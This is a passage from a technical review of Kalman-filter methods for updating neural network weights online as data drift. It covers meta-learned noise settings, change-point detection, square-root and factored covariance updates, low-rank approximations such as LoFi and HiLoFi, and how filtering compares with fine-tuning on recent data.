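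The training data came from 9.5 hours of autonomous driving on sand, mud, gravel and vegetation. For each segment, the training procedure runs the filter over 20 seconds of driving, predicts the next 5 seconds and measures the error. It then passes the gradient of that error back through all the filter's updates to improve Q, R, the starting covariance and the alternative sets of weights. This is meta-learning, because the training improves how the model later adapts.

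This system and a model that had trained on the same data but did not adapt each drove a full-size off-road vehicle for four runs of three laps. With adaptation, the average prediction error fell from 4.88 to 3.10 metres, and the average time per run fell from 155 to 131 seconds. The vehicle crossed its rollover safety limit an average of 3.8 times per run, compared with 13 without adaptation.

Four runs per system is a small sample, and the comparison does not show whether the learned rate was responsible. The simulations provide better evidence on that question, with 25 runs per system on each of four maps. They included the same kind of filter on the ordinary model, without meta-learning, and a method that fitted the mixing weights by least squares over a sliding window. The table gives the prediction errors in metres.

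| Map | No adaptation | Sliding window | Filter without meta-learning | Filter with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, few obstacles | 7.19 | 5.71 | 4.54 | 2.96 |
| Shallow, many obstacles | 7.62 | 5.00 | 4.45 | 2.19 |
| Steep, few obstacles | 8.17 | 5.21 | 4.25 | 3.67 |
| Steep, many obstacles | 9.03 | 5.35 | 4.64 | 4.65 |

Meta-learning clearly helped on the shallow maps and made no difference on the hardest map. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the adaptation rate, because meta-learning changed Q and R together with the alternative sets of weights. Better predictions also did not always improve the driving. On the shallow map with many obstacles, the meta-learned system crossed the rollover limit 5.3 times per run, compared with 3.6 times without adaptation. On the steep maps it was safer but slower.

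Q and R stay fixed after training. Most training segments contained only one type of terrain, so the learned Q may be too small for a sudden move from gravel to mud. Levy and colleagues also note that driving straight on flat ground may not vary the inputs enough for useful adaptation. At low speed, their method shrinks the corrections to the mixing weights but still adds Q to the covariance at every update, so the variance can keep growing in directions the data don't constrain, a problem called wind-up.

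### Adapting when a detector reports a change

Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, vary the amount of adaptation from moment to moment in KalmanNet, the filter whose gain comes from a neural network. They update the network's weights by gradient steps, but still have to choose how fast the weights adapt.

A second network, the detector, takes the sizes of recent innovations as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It learns beforehand, from simulated or recorded runs with known true states, to give high scores when KalmanNet's error is large. KalmanNet's weights change only when the score exceeds a threshold, with a learning rate that rises in proportion to the excess. Each update reduces the squared innovation, so the method needs no true states during use.

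One test used the recorded path of a ground robot with artificial position measurements. Halfway through each run, the variance of the measurement noise rose 500-fold without warning. The mean squared error was 0.09 with the detector, 0.77 when KalmanNet updated at every step, and 8.2 when it never updated. A standard Kalman filter that kept the old noise setting had an error of 0.38, about half that of constant updating. The detector also cut the number of updates from 22,200 to 10,705, or by about half, as one would expect if updates continued for as long as the noise stayed high.

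The quality of the measurements changed in this test, but the robot's motion did not. In the same situation, a filter over weights should raise R and adapt more slowly. A rule that raised Q whenever innovations became large would make it adapt faster.

Knowing what has changed still gives lower error than only detecting a change. In a simulation of a moving target whose process noise rose abruptly, a standard Kalman filter with the correct new noise setting had a mean squared position error of 0.016, compared with 0.072 for the method with the detector. The error was 0.23 for the frozen network and 1.2 for the constantly updated one.

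The detector is also least dependable for the slow drift that fouling causes. Zhang and colleagues caution that it may react late, or not at all, to drift much slower than its window of recent innovations. A longer window would help but would delay the response to abrupt changes. Each run in their experiments contained a single change, so it is unclear how the method would behave over months of operation with many changes.

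## Square-root filters and numerical stability

Every rule for setting the speed of adaptation works through P, which a computer stores with a limited number of digits. Rounding errors can turn P into an invalid covariance matrix. The filter may then stop learning or move its predictions away from the measurements. A square-root filter avoids this by storing a factor of P, from which it can always rebuild a valid covariance.

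### What makes a covariance matrix valid

The covariance matrix P must be symmetric, because the covariance of w1 with w2 equals that of w2 with w1. It must also be positive semidefinite, meaning no linear combination of the weights has a negative variance. Positive diagonal entries do not guarantee this. If two weights each have variance 1 and their stored covariance is 1.1, the variance of w1 − w2 is 1 + 1 − 2 × 1.1 = −0.2, which is impossible.

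The filter still uses this negative variance. If the output is w1 − w2 and R = 0.3, the innovation variance S is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and the update changes the prediction by −0.2 / 0.1 = −2 times the innovation, so a reading 1 unit above the prediction lowers the prediction by 2. The update also makes P worse by taking the variance of w1 − w2 from −0.2 to −0.6. The damage is this large because the negative variance is close to R in magnitude. With R = 100, the same P would do almost no harm.

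### How subtraction ruins P

The Kalman filter's covariance update, P = P⁻ − K H P⁻, can lose precision in the subtraction. After a very accurate measurement, the two terms are almost equal, so their leading digits cancel and the remainder is mostly rounding error.

For a single weight with P = 1, H = 1 and R = 10⁻⁹, S is 1 + 10⁻⁹. Single precision, a 32-bit format common in neural-network software, keeps about seven significant digits, so S rounds to 1. The gain is then 1 / 1 = 1 and the new P is 1 − 1 = 0, but the true variance is PR / (P + R), or about 10⁻⁹.

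The gain is almost right, since the exact value is 0.999999999. But at the next measurement, the estimate and the new reading are equally reliable, so the gain should be 0.5. The filter instead computes 0 / (0 + 10⁻⁹) = 0. Without process noise, P stays at zero and the weight never changes again, however large the later innovations are.

Double precision, with about 16 digits, would handle this case but takes twice the memory. The example is also extreme. Hager and colleagues started their filter with variances 100,000 times R. At that ratio, the error in the new variance is at most about 1 percent after one update of a single weight in single precision. However, Rivals and Personnaz got their best results with R practically zero, where this kind of failure becomes likely.

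With fewer digits, rounding can make a variance negative. Suppose P = 7, H = 1.3 and R = 0.001, and the computer keeps three significant digits, roughly as in 16-bit half precision. Then HP = 9.1, S rounds to 11.8 and the gain K rounds to 0.771. The product KHP rounds to 7.02, so the new P, computed as P − KHP, is −0.02 instead of 0.0006. Pattipati (2008), in lecture notes on recursive least squares (a Kalman filter for constant weights in a linear model), calls this minus sign the major problem of the method.

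Adding process noise Q masks some of the damage, because it lifts a variance of zero or slightly below zero back above zero. This may be why a little process noise stopped the decline that Duran-Martin attributed to numerical instability. But Q is also meant to model drift, and keeping P valid may require a larger Q than modeling the drift does.

### The square-root update

For one weight, the filter stores F = √P. It puts F and √R into a small array and rotates the rows until the lower left entry is zero:

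| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Before, row 1 | √R | 0 |
| Before, row 2 | H F | F |
| After, row 1 | √S | K √S |
| After, row 2 | 0 | new F |

The rotation is an orthogonal transformation, which means that it preserves the length of each column and the inner product of the two columns. This is enough to identify the entries after the rotation:

- The squared length of the first column gives S = R + H²P.
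- The inner product gives √S × K√S = H F × F, so K = HP / S.
- The squared length of the second column gives K²S + (new F)² = P, so (new F)² = P − K H P.

These are the ordinary filter equations, but the computer never carries out the last subtraction. The rotation produces the new factor directly as

new F = F × √R / √S

In the example, F = 1 and √R = 3.16 × 10⁻⁵. The value of √S still rounds to 1 and the gain is still 1, but the new factor is 3.16 × 10⁻⁵, whose square is the correct variance of 10⁻⁹. At the next measurement, √R, HF and F all equal 3.16 × 10⁻⁵, and the rotation gives the correct values of √S = 4.47 × 10⁻⁵ and a gain of 0.5.

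With many weights, F is an upper triangular matrix with FᵀF = P, a matrix factor of R replaces √R, and FHᵀ replaces HF. The QR decomposition, a standard library routine, then performs the rotation. It factors the array into an orthogonal matrix, which the filter discards, and an upper triangular one. *Square Root-Factorized Covariance Steering* (2026) notes that this factorization is unique if the array has full rank and the triangular matrix is required to have positive diagonal entries. Flipping the sign of a row in F would not matter, because FᵀF stays the same.

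The network with two weights from the earlier example, where both variances and R were 0.1 and H was (1.573, 0.462), gives these arrays:

| | First column | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, row 1 | 0.316 | 0 | 0 |
| Before, row 2 | 0.497 | 0.316 | 0 |
| Before, row 3 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.316 |
| After, row 1 | 0.607 | 0.259 | 0.076 |
| After, row 2 | 0 | 0.181 | −0.109 |
| After, row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.287 |

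Dividing 0.259 and 0.076 by 0.607 gives the gains 0.427 and 0.125, as before. The lower right block is the new factor. Its first column gives the variance of w1, 0.181² = 0.033, and its second column gives that of w2, 0.109² + 0.287² = 0.094. The covariance is 0.181 × (−0.109) = −0.020.

*Implementation of GENFIT2 as an experiment independent track-fitting framework* (2019) describes software that reconstructs particle paths in physics experiments. Its appendix proves the general case by multiplying each array by its transpose, and attributes the poor numerical behaviour of the usual formulas to the cancelling terms.

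In *A Square-Root Kalman Filter Using Only QR Decompositions*, Tracy (2022) adds process noise in a similar way, stacking F on top of a factor of Q and taking the QR decomposition to get a factor of P + Q.

FᵀF is a valid covariance however inaccurate F becomes, because the variance it assigns to any combination of weights is a sum of squares and so cannot be negative. *Improved Discrete-Time Kalman Filtering within Singular Value Decomposition* (2016) stresses that factored filters still make rounding errors. Those errors cannot produce an invalid P, provided that the filter works on the factors throughout.

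The method came out of the Apollo programme. Tracy recounts that the guidance computer, with its 15-bit fixed-point arithmetic, could not run an ordinary Kalman filter. James Potter, a graduate student at MIT, solved the problem by storing factors of the covariance matrix, which gave the same accuracy with half as many bits. Fewer bits are enough because square roots span a smaller range. In the example with one weight, variances of 1 and 10⁻⁹ differ by nine orders of magnitude, but their square roots differ by only four and a half.

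### Joseph form and UD factorisation

A simpler repair keeps P and changes only the formula. The Joseph form is the matrix version of the variance formula from the single-number filter:

new P = (I − K H) P⁻ (I − K H)ᵀ + K R Kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix. The formula adds two valid covariances where the usual one subtracts. It gives 0 + 10⁻⁹ in the single-precision example, which is correct, and 0.000594 in the three-digit example, where the true value is 0.000592. The formula holds for any gain, so a slightly wrong K does little harm.

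Even so, the computer loses some information as soon as it stores P itself. Take the line y = ax + b again, with a plant that always runs at x = 1. Suppose a has variance 0.25, b has variance 0.25 + 10⁻⁹ and their covariance is −0.25, so that a + b has variance 10⁻⁹. Single precision rounds the variance of b to 0.25, which makes the variance of a + b zero before any update. A factor with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 3.16 × 10⁻⁵) preserves the variance of a + b.

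UD factorisation writes P as U D Uᵀ, where U is upper triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is diagonal. For one weight, D is the variance, and the update multiplies it by R/S, which again gives 10⁻⁹ without a subtraction. The method needs no square roots, which helps on slow flight computers. *Comparison of Factorization-Based Filtering for Landing Navigation* simulated a lunar descent and found that filters using either UD or Cholesky factors (triangular factors like F) were more stable than the conventional form.

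Verhaegen and Van Dooren (1986), in *Numerical Aspects of Different Kalman Filter Implementations*, compared the methods on a realistic problem, reconstructing an aircraft's flight path. They ran each filter in single precision and treated double-precision results as exact. In one test, the ordinary filter's error in P kept growing, almost entirely because P lost its symmetry. Averaging P with its transpose after every step stopped the growth, and so did the Joseph form. With either fix, the error in P was still about ten times as large as the square-root filter's.

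Their theory explains the growth. Later measurements shrink a symmetric error in P, but an asymmetric error changes only through the state equation. A random-walk model carries the weights forward unchanged, so asymmetric errors never fade, and each step adds new ones. If the model instead multiplies the weights by a factor below 1 at each step, the asymmetry fades too. In a second test, Verhaegen and Van Dooren made the aircraft model stable, so that its state also decayed. The ordinary filter then worked well and computed the gain about as accurately as the square-root filter, although its P was less accurate. They conclude that, contrary to a common claim, square-root filters do not necessarily improve the gain or the estimates where an ordinary filter works. For a small network in double precision, keeping P symmetric may therefore be enough.

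### Square-root filters without derivatives

The unscented filter replaces linearisation with sampling. For a network with L weights, it uses 2L + 1 settings of the weights, spread around the current estimate according to a square root of P. It runs the network at each setting and estimates the mean and covariance of the output from weighted averages of the results. It needs no Jacobian, but in its standard form it factorises P again at every step, which takes computation that grows with L³.

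In *The Square-Root Unscented Kalman Filter for State and Parameter-Estimation* (2001), van der Merwe and Wan avoided this by carrying the factor from step to step. For network weights, this reduces the computation to O(L²), where L is the number of weights, the same as for the extended filter. A companion paper from the same year, *Efficient Derivative-Free Kalman Filters for Online Learning*, adds a square-root version of the central difference filter, a similar filter that spaces its samples differently.

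Van der Merwe and Wan trained two small networks with square-root filters. One, with 12 hidden neurons, learned to compute the position of a robot's hand from two joint angles. The other, with two hidden layers of 10, learned to assign points to four interlocking regions. On both, the square-root filters learned about as well as the extended Kalman filter. Van der Merwe and Wan expected this, because the equation for the weights is linear and only the output is nonlinear. When they estimated a chaotic time series, where the state equation is also nonlinear, the square-root filter was clearly more accurate than the extended filter and about 10 percent faster, but this timing does not apply to network training.

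They nevertheless call the square-root unscented filter the logical replacement for the extended filter in all such applications, including network training. The network tests support only the weaker claim that it performs as well as the extended filter without needing derivatives. Derivatives take little computation for a neural network. The cracker network has 31 outputs and needs 31 backward passes per measurement, whereas an unscented filter would need 2,001 forward passes for a network with just 1,000 weights. Both tests also made repeated passes over a fixed problem, so they do not show how well the filters track drift.

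Allowing for drift also takes more computation in the square-root form. Adding Q to the diagonal of P takes one addition per weight, but the QR decomposition of F stacked on a factor of Q takes O(L³) operations. Van der Merwe and Wan offer two ways to avoid this decomposition. A forgetting factor only rescales F, but it brings back the risk of wind-up. The other method increases the diagonal entries of F until every variance has risen by the right amount. This also changes the covariances, an effect they describe as apparently negligible. In the example with two weights, adding 0.01 to each variance in this way would move the covariance from −0.020 to −0.022, whereas true process noise would not change it.

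Their update also still contains a subtraction, because it ends with a Cholesky downdate, which computes the factor of P⁻ − K S Kᵀ from the factor of P⁻. In the single-precision example, the result is √(1 − 1) = 0, so the filter still loses the variance. Tronarp (2024), in *Numerically robust square root implementations of statistical linear regression filters and smoothers*, demonstrates the problem with a related method that estimates the path of a turning object from all the measurements together. On 100 simulated paths, a version with downdates worked in double precision but could not run in single precision. A version that used only QR decompositions ran in both, with indistinguishable errors.

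Tronarp's method requires every sample to have a positive weight, but the unscented filter can give its central sample a negative one. Kulikova and Kulikov (2023) explain that, because of such negative weights, an equivalent square-root form is not always available. The extended filter does not have this problem, since its array contains only the Jacobian and factors of P and R. For larger networks, *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* also keeps a Cholesky factor, but only for the last layer.

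### A filter with 268 million weights

Deliberately compressing P can damage it far more than rounding individual numbers does. Menzen, Kok and Batselier (2026), in *Tensor network square root Kalman filter for online Gaussian process regression*, estimated 4¹⁴ = 268,435,456 weights on an ordinary laptop. The full P would have about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries. A tensor network avoids storing them by representing the matrix as a chain of small arrays whose products give its entries. The sizes of the links between the arrays, called ranks, determine how much detail the chain can hold.

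Each update increases the ranks of the tensor network representing the covariance P, so an earlier filter compressed P again after every update. Compression could make P lose positive definiteness, and the filter then diverged. Menzen and colleagues compress the square-root factor of P instead, so the covariance stays valid however coarse the compression is. In a small test with 64 weights and ranks high enough to avoid any compression loss, their filter matched the ordinary Kalman filter to every reported digit.

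The comparison of the two tensor-network filters used a benchmark of 1,024 training and 1,024 test measurements from a system of connected tanks. The covariance rank in the table is the square of the factor's rank.

| Covariance rank | Earlier filter | Square-root filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable | Nearly the same as the earlier filter |
| 4 | Diverged | Better predictions and uncertainty estimates than at rank 1 |
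| 16 | Diverged | Lower prediction error, but mostly worse uncertainty estimates |

The last row shows that a valid covariance can still be a poor estimate of the uncertainty. Unlike a neural network, the model is also linear in its weights, so it has no linearisation error. Its weights are coefficients of products of basis functions, with four functions for each of 14 inputs, and this regular structure suits a tensor network. The weights of an ordinary neural network lack this structure, so the result is little evidence of how well one could compress their covariance.

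### Errors that remain with exact arithmetic

A square-root filter computes the same update as an ordinary Kalman filter with less rounding error, but it doesn't correct an update that is wrong for other reasons. The filter for b, which was overconfident because its Q was too small for a steady drift, would be just as overconfident in square-root form. Verhaegen and Van Dooren show that the effects of small relative errors in Q or R obey the same bounds as those of rounding errors of the same size. A 1 percent error in R is therefore comparable to computing with two digits, and engineers rarely know R that accurately.

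The same holds for poor linearisation and bad data. After the false reading of 12 in the two-weight network, the square-root update would produce the same large jump and the same small variance.

In a technical bulletin on navigation filters, NASA (2020) recommends handling such failures with controls outside the update equations. Operators should be able to change the noise settings during a mission and reset the covariance without altering the current estimate. They should also keep a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered since the filter started, so they can restart from it. For a neural network, the equivalent is a stored copy of the weights from before the first online update.

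## Reducing the cost for large networks

The covariance P takes far more memory than a backup copy of the weights. For a network with one million weights, the copy takes 4 megabytes in single precision. P has an entry for every pair of weights, so it has 10¹² entries and takes 4 terabytes. Each measurement can change all of these entries, so the time per update grows with the square of the number of weights. Chang and colleagues say it grows with the cube because they count an inversion of P, but updating through the gain avoids that inversion.

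Ten vectors of a million entries each take only 40 megabytes in total. To save memory and computation, some filters replace the covariance matrix P with a few such vectors or some small matrices. These filters differ in which information from P they lose.

### Ignoring covariances between groups of weights

The decoupled filters of Puskorius and Feldkamp keep only the covariances within each group of weights, which makes P block-diagonal. All groups still share one innovation, and its variance is a sum over the groups:

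S = H₁P₁H₁ᵀ + H₂P₂H₂ᵀ + … + R

The filter then computes a separate gain for each group, dividing by this shared S. If each group had its own S, each group's update would be sized to correct the whole innovation, and the combined updates could overshoot.

With 1,000 groups of 1,000 weights, P has 10⁹ entries and takes 4 gigabytes. If every weight forms its own group, P holds only the million variances, which take 4 megabytes.

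In the network with two weights, this diagonal filter discards the negative covariance that led the full filter to lower w2 and raise w1 at the second measurement, so it lowers both weights. The prediction at x = 1, the input of the first measurement, then falls from 1.118 to 1.021 with the diagonal filter and to 1.063 with the full filter. The diagonal filter's second correction therefore undoes about 1.8 times as much of the first as the full filter's does.

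Other researchers have argued that diagonal approximations work well in deep enough networks, but Chang and colleagues say this has not been their experience.

### Keeping the strongest combinations

LoFi, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, approximates the inverse of P, called the precision matrix:

P⁻¹ ≈ D + W Wᵀ

D is diagonal, and W has L columns, each with one entry per weight. This form suits the filter because each measurement adds HᵀR⁻¹H to the inverse of P. For a network with one output, that term is the column Hᵀ/√R multiplied by its own transpose. The filter could therefore append this column to W without any approximation, but W would grow with every measurement.

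To stop this growth, LoFi uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to rewrite the columns as perpendicular directions, ordered by how much they contribute. It keeps the L strongest and adds to D only the diagonal of what the others contribute to the precision matrix. This keeps the matrix's diagonal exact but discards some information about how the weights' errors are related.

After the second measurement in the two-weight example, the errors in the weights have a correlation of −0.34. LoFi with L = 1 gives −0.45, and a diagonal filter gives 0. LoFi computes the gain before it discards anything, so the inaccurate correlation affects only later updates. Adding process noise requires no further approximation, because the result still has the form D + WWᵀ.

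With L = 10, a network with a million weights needs 11 vectors, which take up 44 megabytes. The time per update grows in proportion to the number of weights and to the square of the sum of L and the number of outputs. At that L, an update of the cracker network, with its 31 outputs, would take about 14 times as long as with a single output.

### A full covariance for the last layer only

Another option is to filter only the last layer, with a full covariance, as Titsias and colleagues did. The filter then cannot correct the features that the hidden layers compute. This restriction matters because Hammond and colleagues, whose subset filter selects weights by their gradients, found that useful changes spread over all layers.

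HiLoFi, the main method in *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making*, also updates the hidden layers. It stores a Cholesky factor of the last layer's covariance Pₗ and approximates the hidden layers' covariance as CᵀC, where C has only d rows. It drops the covariances between the two groups. One step works as follows:

1. The network predicts the output, which gives the innovation e. Backpropagation gives the Jacobians Hₗ for the last layer and Hₕ for the hidden layers.
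2. A QR decomposition gives a factor of the innovation variance, S = Hₗ(Pₗ + qₗI)Hₗᵀ + Hₕ(CᵀC + qₕI)Hₕᵀ + R, where qₗ and qₕ are the process noise variances.
3. The gains are Kₗ = (Pₗ + qₗI)Hₗᵀ/S and Kₕ = (CᵀC + qₕI)Hₕᵀ/S. The filter changes each group of weights by its gain times e.
4. A second QR decomposition updates the last layer's factor in Joseph form.
5. For the hidden layers, the filter stacks C(I − KₕHₕ)ᵀ on √R Kₕᵀ, which adds one row per output. An SVD reduces the stack to the d strongest directions, and the filter adds qₕ to the variance of each.

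The noise qₕ has a larger role here than in an ordinary filter, because without it the hidden weights could move only along the d directions in the initial C. When qₕ is above zero, every hidden weight also takes a small gradient step.

To save computation, HiLoFi uses qₗ in the gain but leaves it out of the stored covariance of the last layer, which slows adaptation. For a single number with R = 1 and a process noise of 0.01, the steady gain is 0.019 under this rule, compared with 0.095 in an ordinary filter. Matching the ordinary gain would take a process noise of about 0.055. The rule also stops the variance of untested combinations in the last layer from growing, which avoids wind-up there, but the d stored directions in the hidden layers can still wind up.

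The table gives the memory each method would need for a network with 648,010 weights and hidden layers of 500 neurons. Chang and colleagues used this network in their tests.

| Stored uncertainty | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full covariance | 1.7 terabytes |
| One block per layer | 870 gigabytes |
| One block per neuron | 1.7 gigabytes |
| HiLoFi with d = 10 | 126 megabytes |
| Last layer only | 100 megabytes |
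| LoFi with L = 10 | 29 megabytes |
| Diagonal | 2.6 megabytes |

### The error bound for HiLoFi

The paper also gives an upper bound on the error that one HiLoFi step adds to the covariance. It measures the error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all entries. The bound adds up three sources of error:

- the process noise that the filter leaves out to save computation, in proportion to qₗ and qₕ
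- the hidden-layer directions that the SVD discards, measured by the square root of the sum of their squared variances
- the covariances between the last layer and the hidden layers, measured by the size of KₗRKₕᵀ

Setting both noise variances to zero would make the bound smallest, but the paper warns that this may make the filter perform worse.

The third term of the bound appears too small. The proposition gives it as twice the squared size of KₗRKₕᵀ, whereas the proof has no square. Neither version holds for the first update of the two-weight network, with w2 as the last layer and no process noise. HiLoFi drops the covariance of −0.020, which appears twice in P, so the error is at least 0.028. The bound is 0.011 without the square and 0.00006 with it. The dropped covariance is −KₗSKₕᵀ, where S includes the uncertainty in the weights as well as R. The bound is therefore useful as a list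 of error sources but not as a guarantee.

It also leaves out linearisation error, so no term would reflect a bad jump such as the one after the false reading of 12 in the two-weight network. The bound covers a single step, so it does not show how errors accumulate over a long stream.

### Tests on changing data

Chang and colleagues tested LoFi on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes. In one stream, they scrambled the pixels in a new way after every 300 images, ten times in all. In another, the rotation angle changed gradually over 2,000 images. They compared LoFi with two diagonal filters, online gradient descent, and gradient training that also reused the last ten examples.

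LoFi with L = 10 made the fewest errors on both streams and on unchanged data. On the unchanged data, the diagonal filters and online gradient descent learned most slowly. Raising L above about 10 helped little. On an easier stream, which introduced new pairs of classes, the methods performed almost the same.

Chang and colleagues also say that LoFi needs no step size, but it still has settings for the starting precision, the process noise, the decay of the weights and, for regression, R. They tuned these with an automated search, which may be hard to do for a plant whose future drift is unknown.

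A full covariance was too large to store in these tests, so they do not show how much accuracy LoFi loses compared with the full filter. A network of 50 hidden neurons was small enough to compare the two. On a small data set about the energy use of buildings, the full filter learned fastest, followed by LoFi. L-RVGA, which also uses a diagonal and low-rank precision matrix, was slightly more accurate than LoFi on some other small data sets but took about 20 times as long.

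The HiLoFi paper found no clear difference between methods when a network classified 60,000 handwritten digits in one pass and received the correct label each time. Gradient training with a small buffer of recent examples did as well as the filters. The comparison averaged accuracy over 5,000 images at a time, which could hide faster early learning by one of the methods.

The covariance was more useful in bandit problems, where the learner chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. In the digit version, the learner earns 1 for choosing the right label and 0 for any other, and a wrong choice doesn't reveal the right label. The learner therefore has to try uncertain options, and the covariance indicates which ones are uncertain. Thompson sampling does this by drawing a random set of weights from the filter's distribution and choosing the action with the highest predicted reward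 under those weights.

Over 8,000 steps, LoFi with Thompson sampling earned more reward than LoFi with occasional random actions, and both earned more than gradient training with random actions. In the HiLoFi paper's version of the task, HiLoFi and its two variants with more compressed covariances earned the most.

A more realistic bandit test used records from a video recommender whose data changed over time. The learner chose among the next ten videos a user watched, and the reward depended on how much of the chosen video the user played.

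| Method | Average daily reward | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| HiLoFi | Highest | Second lowest |
| One low-rank covariance for all layers | Lower, similar to LoFi | Lower than LoFi |
| LoFi | Lower | Higher than the single low-rank covariance |

The computing time of HiLoFi and LoFi scales in the same way, but LoFi needs extra matrix inversions at each step. On a set of fixed optimisation problems, a method that repeatedly retrained on stored data found better solutions than HiLoFi but took longer. Storing data is less attractive under drift because old examples may no longer be right.

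### Tracking a learned state

All these filters still track every weight they update. A subspace filter instead expresses the weights as w = Az + b and tracks only z, a short list of numbers. Duran-Martin describes subspace filters that estimate the matrix A and the offset b in a warm-up phase.

*Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear formula with a neural network called the lifting map, which turns z into weights. Its method, AURA, runs an ordinary extended Kalman filter on z. When z has 500 numbers, P has 250,000 entries and takes up 1 megabyte of memory.

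The lifting map can be much larger. A single linear layer that turns 500 numbers into 100,000 weights has 50 million weights of its own. The filter has to evaluate and differentiate the map at every update, so a short z does not by itself ensure that the method takes little computation.

The procedure trains before deployment, on recorded sequences in which the data change. Each time step has several labelled examples. The filter updates z with the first, and the procedure measures the network's error on the others. It then passes the gradient back through the updates, as the procedure of Levy and colleagues does, here to improve the lifting map, the rule for how z changes over time, and optionally Q and R.

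Gerson and colleagues tested AURA on images with a gradually changing mixture of noise, blur and other distortions. Each of the 1,000 steps had 100 images, up to 15 of them labeled. The table gives the error rate in percent, averaged over three runs. ROID is a test-time adaptation method that uses all 100 images but none of the labels.

| Method | Labels per step | Distorted digits | Distorted photographs, 10 classes | Distorted photographs, 100 classes |
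|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 37.4 |
| Online gradient descent | 15 | 4.5 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| Last-layer filter | 15 | 12.2 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| AURA | 5 | 2.8 | 16.1 | 29.5 |
| AURA | 15 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 26.7 |
| ROID | 0 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 26.5 |

AURA clearly beat the other two methods that learned from labels. Gerson and colleagues also write that it outperformed every batch method on the first two data sets with as few as five labels, but in their results ROID did slightly better than AURA with five labels. However, AURA can update after each image, while ROID has to wait for a batch.

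The last-layer filter was at a disadvantage on the photographs with 100 classes because Gerson and colleagues used a diagonal covariance for it. The last layer there has about 100,000 weights, so a full covariance would take 40 gigabytes.

A test on a simulated wireless receiver measured AURA's accuracy in a case where its memory savings matter little. Each of the receiver's networks has only 868 weights, so a full covariance matrix takes just 3 megabytes. After a short start-up phase, the receiver had six labelled signals per frame to adapt to a changing radio channel. AURA had the lowest bit error rate, ahead of online gradient descent and of filters with full, diagonal, and diagonal plus low-rank matrices.

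AURA therefore did better than a filter that kept every covariance. A plausible reason is that the usual random walk lets every weight drift independently, whereas AURA learned from earlier channels which changes tend to occur together. This could also be its main weakness, because if a plant changes in a way the training sequences did not contain, the lifting map may be unable to produce the right weights, whatever the measurements are.

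The theory gives little reassurance on this point. Gerson and colleagues assume that a few numbers are enough to recover the best weights at any time. They prove that small changes in the data change those numbers only slightly, but only for a loss function with a much simpler shape than neural networks usually have. They describe the result as qualitative support.

### The largest networks tested

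Among networks of reported size, the largest in which these studies filtered all the weights had 648,010 weights. Menzen and colleagues estimated 268 million weights, but their model was linear in its weights. Gerson and colleagues used large image networks but adapted only the last layer and some of the normalisation settings. They left out filters over all the weights because even the diagonal and low-rank versions would have taken too much computation in their setting.

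A language model with seven billion weights is about 10,000 times as large as the network that Chang and colleagues used. For a model that size, LoFi with L = 10 would need about 308 gigabytes of memory on top of the model itself. HiLoFi would fail because it needs a full covariance for the last layer, which has one weight for each combination of a feature and a word or word fragment in the vocabulary. With 4,096 features and 100,000 fragments, the layer has 410 million weights, far too many for a full covariance.

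Adapters would make the problem smaller by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small number of added ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a common design adds two thin matrices. If each is 8 wide, they have 65,536 weights in total. A full covariance for these weights would take 17 gigabytes of memory, but LoFi with L = 10 would take 2.9 megabytes.

The number of outputs would still be an obstacle. An exact update for a model with 100,000 possible next fragments needs a Jacobian with about 100,000 rows, and normally one backward pass for each row. Using only the gradient for the fragment that actually came next reduces this to one pass, but this shortcut is one reason the match with natural gradient descent is only approximate.

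Gerson and colleagues relate their method to adapters, but they note that adapters are usually trained offline, for a fixed task, with plenty of data and many passes. None of the experiments described here filtered the weights of a language model or an adapter. The memory figures therefore show only that the matrices would fit, not that such a filter would keep a language model accurate as its data change.

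## Fine-tuning on recent data compared with filtering

Fine-tuning avoids the memory problem because it keeps no covariance matrix. It needs only the current weights, recent data and an ordinary training algorithm, so it works for any trainable network. Hammond and colleagues found that most researchers who update learned models of physical systems use fine-tuning. But the weights go out of date between rounds of training.

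### The fine-tuning procedure

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Compare each prediction with the measured output and keep track of the error.
2. Start a round of fine-tuning when the error exceeds a threshold.
3. Take the training data from a window that ends at the latest measurement.
4. Run an optimiser such as Adam over the window several times, starting from the current weights.
5. Stop after a fixed number of passes, or earlier if the training error falls below a target, and put the new weights into use.

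Shang, Zhang and Lu describe detecting drift and then retraining on the latest data as the widely adopted solution. Alarms based on the model's error take little computation, and changes in the inputs that leave accuracy intact don't set them off. But the threshold has to be above the model's ordinary error, or noise alone will trigger retraining. If the threshold is too high, the model runs for months with a tolerable but avoidable error.

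The learning rate and the number of passes determine how far the weights move towards the best fit for the window. Suppose each pass closes 1 percent of the remaining gap between the estimate of the single number b and the window's average. Fifty passes then close about 40 percent of the original gap. At 10 percent per pass, they close 99.5 percent. Stopping early preserves some of the old estimate, as a small Kalman gain does, but unlike the gain, a fixed number of passes does not adjust to how uncertain that estimate is.

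### Choosing the window

A long window averages out noise but includes old data. Suppose b rises by d at every step, R is 1, and training always fits the last n measurements completely. The estimate then trails b by d(n + 1)/2, and the noise adds a variance of 1/n. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting b.

| Window length | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
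| 100 | 25.5 | 0.27 |

A window of 6 is best for the fast drift and one of 27 for the slow drift. A Kalman filter with the best possible gain has errors of 0.29 and 0.06 in these cases, so for a steady drift in one number it is no more accurate than a well-chosen window. Its advantages must come from something else, such as the covariances that protect earlier corrections, or correcting the weights at every step instead of waiting for an alarm.

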